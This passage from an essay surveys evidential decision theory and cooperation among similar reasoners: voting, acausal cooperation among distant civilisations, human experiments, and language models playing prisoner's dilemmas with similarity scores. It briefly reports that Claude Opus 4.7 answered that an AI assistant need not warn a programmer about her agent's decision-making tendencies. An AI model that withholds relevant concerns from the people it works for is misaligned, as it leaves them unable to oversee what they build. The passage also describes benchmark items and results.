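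So she can't decide what to do just from knowing that the players are "60 percent alike". She should cooperate if there is a 60 percent chance that the other's choice follows hers and he would otherwise defect, but she should defect if there is a 60 percent chance that their acts coincide whichever she chooses. Choosing *k* also raises the reference-class problem again, since agreement on a hundred other questions may be weak evidence about whether the other player would join her in this particular switch.

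Kundu and colleagues prove that very similar players can't do much worse than exact copies. In a two-player game, the players' equilibrium score falls short of the best shared score by at most (1 − *k*) times the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. With the standard payoffs and a *k* of 0.9, the shortfall is at most half a point. But games with more than two options may have no similarity equilibrium. In their example, two sellers each choose one of four prices and gain by undercutting each other, and no such equilibrium exists when *k* is between 2/5 and 1/2.

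They offer the concept mainly as a description of how language models reason, and don't expect it to settle how an ideal player should choose. A causal decision theorist who thinks *k* measures only a correlation will defect however high *k* is.

### Agents that predict their own acts

In these models the players start out with beliefs about how alike they are. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes artificial agents that learn this from experience. In the usual theory, a learning agent predicts how the world will respond to its acts but treats its own way of choosing as outside that world. The paper's "embedded" agent also predicts its own acts. It considers hypotheses about whole universes, each including the agent itself and any other agents, and updates their probabilities as it observes what happens.

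An agent's own actions can be evidence about what other agents will do. If the most likely universes are ones in which two agents run on the same model, then one agent's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. The agent takes this evidence into account when it chooses, so it cooperates with an exact copy.

Meulemans and colleagues measure likeness as mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. Suppose a player and her copy each act once, and she is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the copy always matches her, their acts share one bit of information, because learning hers removes all doubt about the copy's. If the match is 90 percent reliable, they share about 0.53 bits. At the evidential threshold of 5/7 they share about 0.14 bits, and if the acts are independent they share none.

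But a player can't decide what to do from the amount of shared information alone. Someone who always did the opposite of what she does would also share one bit with her, and she should defect against him. Exact copies who are both 99.9 percent likely to cooperate share only about 0.01 bits, because each one's choice is already nearly certain, although *a* is still 1 and *b* is still 0. Mutual information would therefore mislead anyone who used it as a score for deciding when to cooperate, but the agents in the theory avoid this problem because they choose by the conditional probabilities themselves.

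Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium, partly inspired by Spohn's. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's behaviour is best given how alike the agents actually are, while in a *subjective embedded equilibrium* it is best given how alike the agent believes they are. They prove that their agents get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent's hypotheses have a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent gave positive probability from the start to the universe it is in.

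This condition is hard to meet, because the actual universe contains other agents who are modelling the first agent while it models them. Meulemans and colleagues show that an idealised agent can meet it. This agent considers every universe that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight. It also uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the device. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that such an agent always starts out expecting its surroundings to resemble it to some degree, because a universe of similar agents takes less information to describe than a universe of different ones.

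This gives a principled reason to expect some likeness before seeing any evidence, but the likeness could be far too small to justify cooperating. The convergence result also concerns agents that learn over many interactions, so it is little help to two strangers who will play once. It also doesn't guarantee that the agents end up cooperating. An agent that always defects never learns what the other would have done if it had cooperated, so two agents could defect forever, each wrongly convinced that if it had cooperated, the other would not have.

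## Many similar reasoners, from voters to distant civilisations

With the standard payoffs, an evidential decision theorist cooperates only if her choice is strong evidence about the other player's. When she faces many players at once, much weaker evidence about each of them can be enough.

Suppose that cooperating costs a player *c*, and that she gains *v* from each of *N* others who cooperates. As before, *a* and *b* are the probabilities that any one of them cooperates if she does and if she doesn't. Write *d* for the gap, *a* − *b*. If she cooperates, she can expect *Na* of the others to cooperate too, so her expected payoff is *Nav* − *c*. If she defects, it is *Nbv*. By Jeffrey's formula she should therefore cooperate when

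*N* × *d* × *v* > *c*.

If there are 1,000 others, *v* is 0.02 and she loses 1 by cooperating, *d* must exceed 0.05. The threshold would be the same with a single partner whose cooperation was worth 20. With a million others, *d* would only have to exceed 0.00005. The number who would cooperate anyway doesn't matter, because she loses the same amount by cooperating whatever they do.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts Hofstadter's letter to this pattern. Each of twenty people can either add $2 to the winnings of each of the other nineteen or take $5 for herself. They get $38 each if all cooperate and $5 each if all defect. A player should cooperate if *d* is above 5/38, or about 0.13.

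### Voting

Even weak links between people's decisions can matter in a national election because so many people are involved. Voting takes an hour or two, and a single vote hardly ever changes who wins. Fullhart (2024) argues in *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* that evidential decision theorists can have a good reason to vote anyway. Suppose Daisy would make a much better US president than Donald, and one of her supporters lives in New Jersey, where forecasters give Daisy a better than 99 percent chance of winning. This supporter's vote will almost certainly make no difference. But whatever leads her to vote or stay at home may also influence similar people in states where the race is close. If so, Daisy is more likely to win the election given that this supporter votes.

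The rule needs a change here, because extra votes are worth nothing unless they change the winner. Fullhart cites an optimistic estimate that one voter in a close state has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. If the New Jersey vote is evidence of 1,000 extra votes for Daisy in such states, it makes Daisy's victory more likely by roughly one in ten thousand. If the supporter values the time it takes to vote at $50, she should vote if Daisy's victory is worth more than $500,000 to her, including the benefit to everyone she cares about. If her vote were evidence of only one extra vote, the threshold would be $500 million.

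Polls weaken the evidence that one person's choice gives about the choices of similar people, but a large electorate can make up for that. In Neal's calculation about the embezzlers, *d* is 1/(*n* + 1) for someone who knows as much as if she had watched *n* similar people. If the supporter has learned as much from polls as she would from watching 10,000 people like herself, *d* is about 0.0001. With ten million such people in the close states, her vote is still evidence of about 1,000 other votes.

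However, whatever brings out Daisy's supporters, such as a plan to raise taxes on the rich, may bring out Donald's too. Fullhart is right that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but the supporter needs to know which is larger. If her vote is evidence of more extra votes for Donald than for Daisy, she should stay at home. Fullhart also accepts the even odder consequence that someone who has voted more or less at random and always backed the loser should vote for Donald, because that would be evidence that Daisy will win.

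A more serious problem is that the supporter knows why she is voting. Oesterheld points out that doing something only for a certain reason is no evidence about what people without that reason will do. Fullhart's evidence for the links is that people of the same party, race or education tend to vote alike. But if the supporter was going to stay at home until she read the evidential argument, her vote is mainly evidence about other people whom the argument has persuaded. If there are 200 of them in the close states, even a perfect link gives her only 200 extra votes. The argument works better for someone whose vote still depends on her ordinary enthusiasm for Daisy, though she may notice that enthusiasm before she votes, and then the tickle defence applies.

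Neal gives the causal reply, comparing voting to his impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which one prediction covers everybody. Whether turnout among similar people is high or low, this supporter's vote doesn't change it, and she saves time by staying at home. Neal's advice not to vote assumes she has none of the other motives most people have for voting. Even a causal decision theorist might vote in a close state, since a one-in-ten-million chance of improving life for a whole country can be worth an hour.

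If everybody accepted the evidential argument, they wouldn't all need to vote. Oesterheld imagines a country of such people and concludes that each should vote with some probability, as in the Platonia dilemma. Most of them would then save the time it takes to vote, and the right result would still be likely.

### Identical agents who don't know where they are

In elections, people's decisions are weakly linked and the number of people is roughly known. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) studies cases where the decisions are perfectly linked but the number of deciders is uncertain. The best known is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, then erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether, when she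 wakes, she should think the chance of heads is a half or a third.

Armstrong asks instead what she should do. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the wakings apart, so whatever she decides on one she decides on the other. Suppose she buys at a price of *x* pounds. After heads she loses *x* once, and after tails she gains 1 − *x* twice. If she adds up the money from both days, she can expect

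½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below 67p. If she instead cares about the average gain per waking, she can expect ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and she should pay no more than 50p. The right price depends on how she values her other waking self's winnings, and she can work it out without settling the dispute about probability.

If Beauty is selfish on each waking, this reasoning needs a further principle, that identical agents should compare only the outcomes in which they act alike, and Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could object to it. He extends the idea to agents who aren't identical using what he calls a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on two agents' joint decisions that comes true if both believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will choose alike" passes this test, but "we will choose differently" fails because two players who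 believed it would both defect. The test doesn't show which linking a player should accept, though, because Armstrong notes that causal decision theorists can also be described as accepting a self-confirming linking, roughly that the other agent will act as if the two decisions were independent.

### Cooperating with distant civilisations

Oesterheld applies the many-player rule to civilisations that can never contact one another. The universe is probably large enough to contain huge numbers of them. Some of their inhabitants presumably think about problems like the prisoner's dilemma much as some people on Earth do, though the match is far less close than with Leslie's double. Oesterheld first called cooperation with these distant reasoners "multiverse-wide superrationality", and researchers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. It is a form of acausal cooperation, meaning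 cooperation between parties with no causal contact.

Suppose a woman cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it by one more unit or do 100 units of good as judged by people with other values. Somewhere else, a man who cares only about art lives in a world full of art, where he could relieve a lot of suffering by giving up a little art. If the two reason alike, her helping his values in her world is evidence that he helps hers in his. Such cooperation only makes sense for people who care what happens in places they will never see. They also have to guess what distant strangers value, and Oesterheld thinks the study of biological and cultural evolution offers at least weak evidence about that.

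The people she helps don't have to be able to help her. In Oesterheld's "donation ladder", each person on a long list can give $5 to the next person or keep $2, without knowing their own position. The person below her can't repay her, but the person above her faces the same choice. By the many-player rule with *N* = 1, she should give if *d* is above 0.4. If people know their positions, they may all keep the $2. The first person has nobody above her, so she keeps hers. The second person foresees this and keeps his, and so on down the list.

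The simple rule leaves out one cost of cooperating at this scale. If the woman helps other people's values, that is also evidence that distant people who share *her* values are doing the same, and each of them gives up some reduction in suffering. Suppose there are *M* such people, and her helping raises the probability that each of them helps by *e*. Then she should cooperate when

*N* × *d* × *v* > *c* × (1 + *M* × *e*).

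This means that *e* can be almost 100 times as large as *d* if there are equal and very large numbers of both kinds of people and helping produces a gain of 100 for a loss of 1. If helping gained only twice what it lost, *e* would have to be less than about twice *d*. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) includes the same kind of loss in a model where agents are uncertain about one another's values. An agent who was sure that everyone else shared her values would have nobody to trade with.

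### Dividing the gains

Treutlein illustrates the gains with two people who live too far apart to affect each other. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's values has diminishing returns, with *x* units spent in one place worth √(2*x*) to him. Bob therefore benefits more when the same total is split between both places than when it is all spent in one.

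| How they spend their resources | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Each spends everything on their own values | 10 | 3.16 |
| Each spends 1.25 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| Each spends 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's | 11.3 | 3.85 |
| Each spends 2.5 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's | 10 | 4.47 |

The second row gives all the gains to Alice, and the last row gives them all to Bob. Alice and Bob can't negotiate, so each has to guess which compromise the other will choose. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains and is roughly the outcome in the third row. It follows from a few plausible principles, so people who have never met might all settle on it.

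Oesterheld instead has everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the parties' values, with weights that give each party the same expected gain. Treutlein proves that any compromise that can't be improved for one party without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of their values. The weights are hard to choose. Putting everyone's values on a common scale and adding them up can leave some people worse off than having no deal at all. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire who agreed to count a beggar's preferences equally with her own would give up half her wealth and get very little in return.

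Treutlein shows that every outcome better for all parties than a Nash equilibrium is one of Spohn's dependency equilibria, so that concept doesn't single out one outcome. The Nash bargaining solution also has a weakness when there are more than two parties, because some of them may do better by leaving the group and compromising among themselves.

The need to divide gains also makes the links harder to rely on. In the third row, Alice spends most of her resources on her own values and Bob spends most of his on Alice's values, so they aren't obviously doing the same thing. They match only in following the same rule. If Alice chooses the third row and Bob, by similar reasoning, chooses the second, she was wrong about what her choice was evidence of.

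### How strong are the links?

Nobody can measure *d* for civilisations we can't observe. Oesterheld doubts that there is a simple way to work out how different agents' decisions are related, and Treutlein leaves the question out of the model. Oesterheld argues that a weak link is enough because there are so many agents. Even if 99.99 percent of them have no link to us, there may be a billion who do. If our cooperating makes each of those 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. But the 1 percentage point is also an assumption, and a link too weak to detect might be too weak to matter, however many civilisations there are.

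Oesterheld adds that the extra cooperation is very likely to occur if the others decide mostly independently, so the player isn't gambling on a tiny chance of a huge prize. This is less clear if their decisions are linked by something they all share. Suppose a billion agents draw from an urn like Jeffrey's, with an unknown proportion of "cooperate" tickets that is probably near one half. For *d* to be 0.01, the player must be unsure of that proportion by about five percentage points either way. If she cooperates, she expects 505 million cooperators instead of 495 million, but in both cases the true number could easily be 50 million higher or lower. The expected gain is still ten million, but she can't be confident that more than 495 million will cooperate.

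Some distant agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld finds this implausible as a general pattern, since learning that one such agent had cooperated would normally make us expect more cooperation from the rest. There is also a mathematical limit on how common opposition can be. If B always does the opposite of A, and C always does the opposite of B, then C always does the same as A. Among *n* agents, the average covariance between two agents' choices (a measure of how far they vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is nearly zero when *n* is large. This rules out a universe in which most agents are strongly opposed to most others. The average could still be zero or slightly negative, and an unusual agent could still be opposed to many others.

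In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that agents may well have much stronger links to those who share their values than to those who don't. In the longer version of the rule, that means *e* is much larger than *d*. Oesterheld had argued that people with very different values can reason alike, because a decision theory tells people how to pursue their goals, whatever those are. His example is Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, who both reject purely causal reasoning but want quite different things. The example shows that *d* needn't be zero, but DiGiovanni's objection is that *d* may be much smaller than *e*. I find the objection persuasive except where one can help others while giving up very little.

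Your decision may also be linked only to the decisions of people who accept this kind of argument. That matters less among distant civilisations than in an election, because a tiny fraction of a vast number can still be large. Oesterheld also thinks cooperators can safely leave everyone else out of the bargain.

Causal decision theorists reject the whole scheme, since nothing anyone does on Earth affects what those civilisations do. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should often follow the evidential one even if she thinks the causal one much more likely. More linked agents mean more at stake if the evidential theory is right, but no more if the causal theory is. Suppose she gives the evidential theory a probability of *p* and measures value in the same units under both. Cooperating costs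 her *c* on either theory, and only the evidential theory counts the others' cooperation as a gain, so by the simple rule she should cooperate when

*p* × *N* × *d* × *v* > *c*.

With *v* = 0.02, *c* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, she would need to be more than 50 percent confident in the evidential theory if there were 1,000 others, but only more than 0.05 percent confident if there were a million. A causal decision theorist can resist this argument by denying that stakes can be compared across the two theories in this way, or by being certain enough of her own theory. If she suspects that *d* is negative, she has more reason to defect as *N* grows.

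## What people and language models do when the other player is like them

Experiments can show whether similar players choose alike, whether they expect to, and whether that expectation affects their choice. The answers can differ. Two strangers may make the same choice only because most people defect. Lewis would have expected a copy to match him and defected anyway. Many people cooperate out of kindness, with no opinion about what the other player will do. None of these findings would settle whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy, because most players could be making the same mistake.

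### Cooperating only while the other's move is unknown

In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) had eighty Princeton undergraduates play a series of one-shot games, each against a different opponent. Several were prisoner's dilemmas. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, a later paper on models of decision-making, the experimenters told the students that they were in a randomly chosen "bonus group" and would sometimes learn the opponent's move before making their own. This let the experimenters compare how often students cooperated with and without that information.

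Students who knew that their opponent had defected cooperated 3 percent of the time, and those who knew that their opponent had cooperated did so 16 percent of the time. When they didn't know, they cooperated in 37 percent of 444 games. This is odd, because a player knows that her opponent must either cooperate or defect, and if she would defect in both cases, then by dominance she should also defect when she doesn't know which it is.

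The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Brainwave Phase Stability*, a paper that fits a model to such data, lists results for seven other prisoner's dilemmas played under the same three conditions.

| What the player knows | Cooperation in the Princeton experiment | Average cooperation in the seven other games |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent defected | 3% | 18% |
| The opponent cooperated | 16% | 23% |
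| Nothing about the opponent's move | 37% | 28% |

In four of the seven games, people cooperated most when they didn't know the opponent's move. In another game, their cooperation rate when they didn't know the move tied for the highest. In the other two, it fell between the rates when they knew the opponent had cooperated and when they knew the opponent had defected, as it should if people think through both possibilities.

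Evidential reasoning fits the Princeton pattern better than a wish to be fair does. A player's own choice can be evidence about her opponent's move only until she learns what that move was. A player who wanted to return a favour would cooperate most when she knew her opponent had cooperated, yet 84 percent of the students defected in that case.

Shafir and Tversky thought people often fail to think through each possibility when they are uncertain, and explained choices in Newcomb's problem the same way. They called one form of this "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's without believing that it can. *Eristic reasoning*, a paper on how people cope with extreme uncertainty, also mentions wishful thinking and loyalty to a principle, and suggests that such thoughts are partly a source of comfort. We can't tell from the cooperation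 rates whether people are using quasi-magical thinking or evidential reasoning, because both predict that people will stop cooperating when they learn the other player's move.

### Acting for the sake of a good sign

People may choose acts because of what they indicate even when there is no other player. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984), 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the forearm in the water again. Some had heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others that they tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance tended to shift in the direction they believed was a sign of good health, even though holding an arm in water for longer does nothing for the heart. Most of them denied having tried to change it.

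In a second experiment, students imagined supporting one of two parties in an election and read a theory about what would decide it. In one version, the result depended on which party's supporters turned out in larger numbers. In the other, it depended on voters who supported neither party. A single vote has the same effect on the count in both versions, but only the first version makes a supporter's decision to vote a sign that like-minded people will vote too. More students said they would vote after reading that version.

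This reasoning is much like Fullhart's argument for voting in New Jersey. But the students with their arms in cold water were also managing the news in the way Lewis complained about. So the experiments don't show that people reserve evidential reasoning for cases where it looks sensible, such as a game against a copy.

The students' denial of what they were doing also matters, because someone who knows that she is holding her arm in the water only to get good news has no reason to believe the news. An evidential decision theorist would notice this, which is the tickle defence again, but self-deception works only if the person doesn't notice. Sloman (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describes four experiments in which people had to follow a dot as quickly as they could. Some learned that being fast was a sign of above-average intelligence, others that it was a sign of below-average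 intelligence. People deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague, not when it gave precise values. Exact figures presumably make it harder to treat one's own effort as something one has merely observed.

### Projecting one's own choice onto others

The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Melissa Acevedo think many people cooperate because they expect others to behave as they do, a tendency known as social projection. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* separates the claim that people form such expectations from the claim that the expectations affect their choices. There is good support for the first claim, since people tend to think others will choose whichever strategy they themselves prefer.

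This need not be a mistake. A player who knows nothing about how often people cooperate has seen one relevant case, her own choice, and in the urn example one case was enough to make a match two thirds likely. So strangers in an experiment who don't know the overall rate of cooperation can reasonably expect to match, even if pairing them at random produces no correlation between partners' choices.

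It is harder to show that projection makes people cooperate. Cooperators usually expect more cooperation than defectors do, which may be because they are projecting. But they may instead have expected cooperation first and wanted to return it, or chosen for some other reason and then adopted a belief that made the choice look sensible. Supporters of the projection theory tested projection against these other explanations in three small studies with a modified prisoner's dilemma, and concluded that only projection explained the results.

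*Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma* also defends acting on the projection. It argues that someone who expects a match is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so a self-interested player has no reason to defect and can cooperate without believing in magic. But this argument puts too much weight on a match being more likely than a mismatch. With the standard payoffs, an evidential decision theorist needs to be more than 5/7 confident of a match to cooperate, so she would defect if she put it at two thirds. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* makes the broader objection that projection may explain a choice psychologically without making it rational.

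Projection doesn't always predict what people do, either. Economists have formalized the idea as co-action equilibrium, which predicts how people will play if each expects the others to act as she does. *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings* (Berger, 2018) tested this theory with a simple two-option game and found no evidence of social projection. Such failures are harder to detect in the prisoner's dilemma, because many other motives also lead people to cooperate in it.

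One of those motives shows up when people can choose how much to cooperate. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Capraro, Jordan and Rand, 2014) reports that people mostly cooperated fully, not at all, or exactly halfway. As the benefit of cooperating rose relative to its cost, more people cooperated fully and fewer refused to cooperate, but a substantial group stayed at exactly half whatever the ratio. It is hard to explain that group by saying they expected the other player to match their choice. If each extra unit of cooperation costs the same and brings the same expected return, a player who wants to maximise her own payoff should cooperate fully or not at all. People who always give half seem to be following a rule of thumb about sharing.

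### Perceived similarity and the payoffs

The psychologist Ilan Fischer has tested more directly whether people cooperate when they think the other player is enough like them. In his theory, a player estimates the matching probability and cooperates if it exceeds the threshold derived earlier from Jeffrey's formula. Fischer offers this rule as both advice and a description of what people do.

Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, recruited 504 students and let each pair form an impression of each other before playing a game. The two sat side by side, separated by a small curtain, and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols came from a basketball player's shots or from coin tosses. They could see each other's guesses for the last six. Then they went to separate cubicles and played one of eight games for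 money. The games included two prisoner's dilemmas that differed only in the payoff for mutual defection.

| | Low-threshold game | High-threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting against a cooperator | 20 | 20 |
| Mutual cooperation | 16 | 16 |
| Mutual defection | 4 | 12 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 1 | 1 |
| Matching probability needed | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Players who cooperated | 73.6% | 43.5% |

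Even a weak reason to expect the players' choices to match can make cooperating better in one of these games but not the other. If a player's only evidence about the other's choice is her own, and she puts the chance that they match at two thirds, cooperating is worth 11 in both games. Defecting is worth about 9.3 in the first and 14.7 in the second, so she should cooperate only in the first.

But someone who had never thought about matching might do the same. If the other player defects, she gets 3 less by cooperating than by defecting in the first game (1 instead of 4), and 11 less in the second. Anyone who is fairly generous but dislikes being exploited has a much stronger reason to defect in the second game.

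The players' impressions of each other are more relevant. After choosing, but before learning the result, each player rated on a line how similar the other's thinking was to their own. In the prisoner's dilemmas, 64.5 percent of players whose ratings fell in the upper half of the line had cooperated, compared with 46.8 percent of those in the lower half. The difference was barely statistically significant. Because the ratings came after the choices, cooperating may also have led some players to judge the other as similar.

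An earlier experiment of Fischer's with 215 undergraduates avoids this problem, because he made players feel more or less similar before they chose. In the low-similarity group, 33 percent cooperated when the threshold was 0.63 and 25 percent when it was 0.8. In the high-similarity group, 59 percent and 34 percent did. Feeling similar therefore made more difference in the game where less similarity was needed, roughly as the theory predicts.

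Similarity could still have worked by making people like each other. Kundu and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday, though a shared birthday is very little evidence of how anyone reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always leaves the other player better off, so people might cooperate either because they like the other player or because they expect to make the same choice. Fischer and Savranevski also used a battle of the sexes game, which separates these explanations a little. Each player either insists on their own favourite outcome or yields to the other's. If both yield, neither gets their favourite, so yielding to someone who also yields leaves them worse off than insisting would. Yet 62 percent of those who saw the other player as similar yielded, compared with 44.8 percent of the rest. Kindness remains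 a possible explanation, however, because yielding helps the other player a great deal if they insist.

These results connect a player's choice with her own impression of her partner, not with what her partner did, so they also don't show that similar people choose alike. The impressions had some basis, since players who had made more of the same guesses about the sequences rated each other as more similar, but the correlation was modest, at 0.37. Agreeing about coin tosses is also weak evidence that two players would agree on whether a match is a reason to cooperate.

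### Language models and similarity scores

No person has an exact copy, but language models, which are programs that generate text, often do, because a company can run the same model many times at once. The program usually chooses each word partly at random, though, so two runs with the same prompt are more like the players drawing from one urn than like Carlsmith's deterministic twins.

Recent language models don't cooperate by default. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in one-shot social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Both large and small models defected throughout, with or without extended reasoning.

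Kundu and colleagues kept the prisoner's dilemma the same but added a sentence about the opponent. They told each model how similar, from 0 to 100 percent, the other agent was to it in how it reasons and reaches conclusions about the same strategic problem. They also told it that each agent was independently trying to maximise its own points and that the other agent could see the same information. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the researchers collected ten answers from each of nine models at each similarity level.

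| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rises to 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o, an older model | Mixes both moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as it rises |

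The six models that went from never cooperating to always cooperating reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. Under evidential reasoning, a model would switch at roughly those scores, though the exact threshold depends on what it assumes about an opponent who doesn't match. The models usually assumed that such an opponent would defect, which makes cooperating better above 50 percent. A few assumed that the opponent would do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75 percent.

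The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for their own benefit. Kundu and colleagues had another model check the reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was important at every score. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of answers. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. If this reasoning reflects how the models decide, the fairness explanation is much weaker for them than for people.

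GPT 5.4 mini reasoned like a causal decision theorist. When told that its opponent was 100 percent similar, it noted that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does, concluded that both would defect, and defected. It didn't treat the expected match as a reason to cooperate.

Claude Haiku 4.5 used both kinds of reasoning. In one answer at a similarity score of 80 percent, it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. In another answer at the same score, it defected on the grounds that both players would recognise defecting as dominant. At 100 percent, it always defected, even though the calculation from its first answer would have favoured cooperating more strongly, by 2 to 1. Greater similarity therefore made it more likely to follow the dominance argument, perhaps because it was more likely to reason that an identical opponent would follow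 the same textbook argument.

Changes to the game mostly had the effects you would expect if players were calculating their own payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no real difference. When cooperating gave the other player a much larger benefit at the same cost, the models that responded to similarity began cooperating at much lower similarity scores. Gemini 3 Flash switched most sharply, at about 50 percent, when set to reason at length. Most models cooperated much less in a game with three players. This is also expected, because if each of the other two has a 50 percent chance of following a player's choice, both will follow it only a quarter of the time.

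The models were less consistent when the same information was worded differently. An opponent who is 90 percent similar is presumably 10 percent different. But when the prompt gave the score as a difference, Gemma 4 31B stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. Three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, sometimes cooperated even when the prompt said that a similarity score was unavailable.

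### Scores that measure nothing

A similarity score is useful only if it measures something relevant to the other player's choice. To test whether the models took this into account, Kundu and colleagues told them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included a very hard academic exam, a personality test, moral dilemmas and questions about Newcomb's problem. Two others were deliberately useless because they compared the players' die rolls or coin tosses. The prompt encouraged the models to consider how relevant the source was.

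The models mostly cooperated at much the same rates whether the similarity score came from decision problems or from a survey of everyday interests. Of the five models tested in this part of the study, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on coin tosses and dice, and GPT 5.4 mini defected as usual. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified those scores as noise, but when such a score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

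That makes it harder to call the models' cooperation good evidential reasoning, since matching coin tosses are no evidence of what the other player will choose. Several models seem to have treated the percentage as the probability that both players would make the same choice, regardless of what it measured. People who are kinder to a stranger who shares their birthday also respond to an irrelevant similarity, though the models did so while writing out expected payoffs.

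The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models. On most tests, nearly all the scores were between 62 and 99 percent, but on the academic exam the models often gave different answers. When models read another model's answers and explanations and rated how similar it was to them, they gave high ratings even on the exam. So models can overestimate how similar they are to others, much as people may when they project.

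Finally, the models played each other after learning their scores. Each model would average 2 points if all cooperated and 1 if all defected.

| Basis of the similarity score | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Academic exam | 1.02 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 |
| Personality test | 1.71 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 |

The higher payoffs show that models cooperate more when they get a suitable score, but not that the score reliably predicted whether two models would match. GPT 5.4 mini defects at every score, so a model that cooperated because of its high agreement with GPT 5.4 mini on moral dilemmas would get nothing. Two models, like Ann and Ben, can agree about almost everything except whether a match is a reason to cooperate.

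A model told only that its opponent runs on the same weights has more reason to expect the same conclusion, but the two may still reason differently. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) in which models learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the models expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model.

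### What models think about decision theory

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for testing language models. Some questions, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case, have a right answer that everyone should accept. Others ask what the model thinks one should do, and its answers to 130 of these show whether it agrees with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. Researchers can therefore tell whether a model misunderstands causal decision theory or understands and rejects it.

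Oesterheld and colleagues found that models which did better on the first kind of question tended to favour evidential decision theory (EDT) on the second. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found the same pattern in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. As Kundu and colleagues quote it, greater capability went with attitudes "more favorable to EDT".

Tewolde and colleagues cite recent work in which models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. This is compatible with the finding above if the prompts don't say who the opponent is, because a capable model can defect against an unidentified opponent and still believe that it should cooperate with a copy.

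The benchmark's scores need careful interpretation. Cooper reviewed the questions where Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, she thought functional decision theory would give the same answer as evidential decision theory, so a preference for the functional view couldn't explain the disagreement. One of these was a disguised version of the smoking case, where evidential theory with the tickle defence would recommend smoking. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. This is the mistake that critics often attribute to evidential decision theorists, but the benchmark counted it as disagreement with them.

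Other questions don't measure a model's own view very well. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an online discussion of Anthropic's report, gives the example of a programmer named Alice, whose AI assistant notices that the agent she is building will learn to act more like a causal than an evidential decision theorist. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counted as a causal answer, but someone could easily prefer evidential decision theory and still see no duty to warn Alice. Cooper found 16 questions like this among those where the model's answers were at least partly non-evidential. These questions probably made the model look less sympathetic to evidential decision theory than it was.

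The trend is still only weak evidence about which theory is right. Companies train their models on overlapping text, so when several capable models give the same answer, those answers aren't independent.

### Training copies against each other

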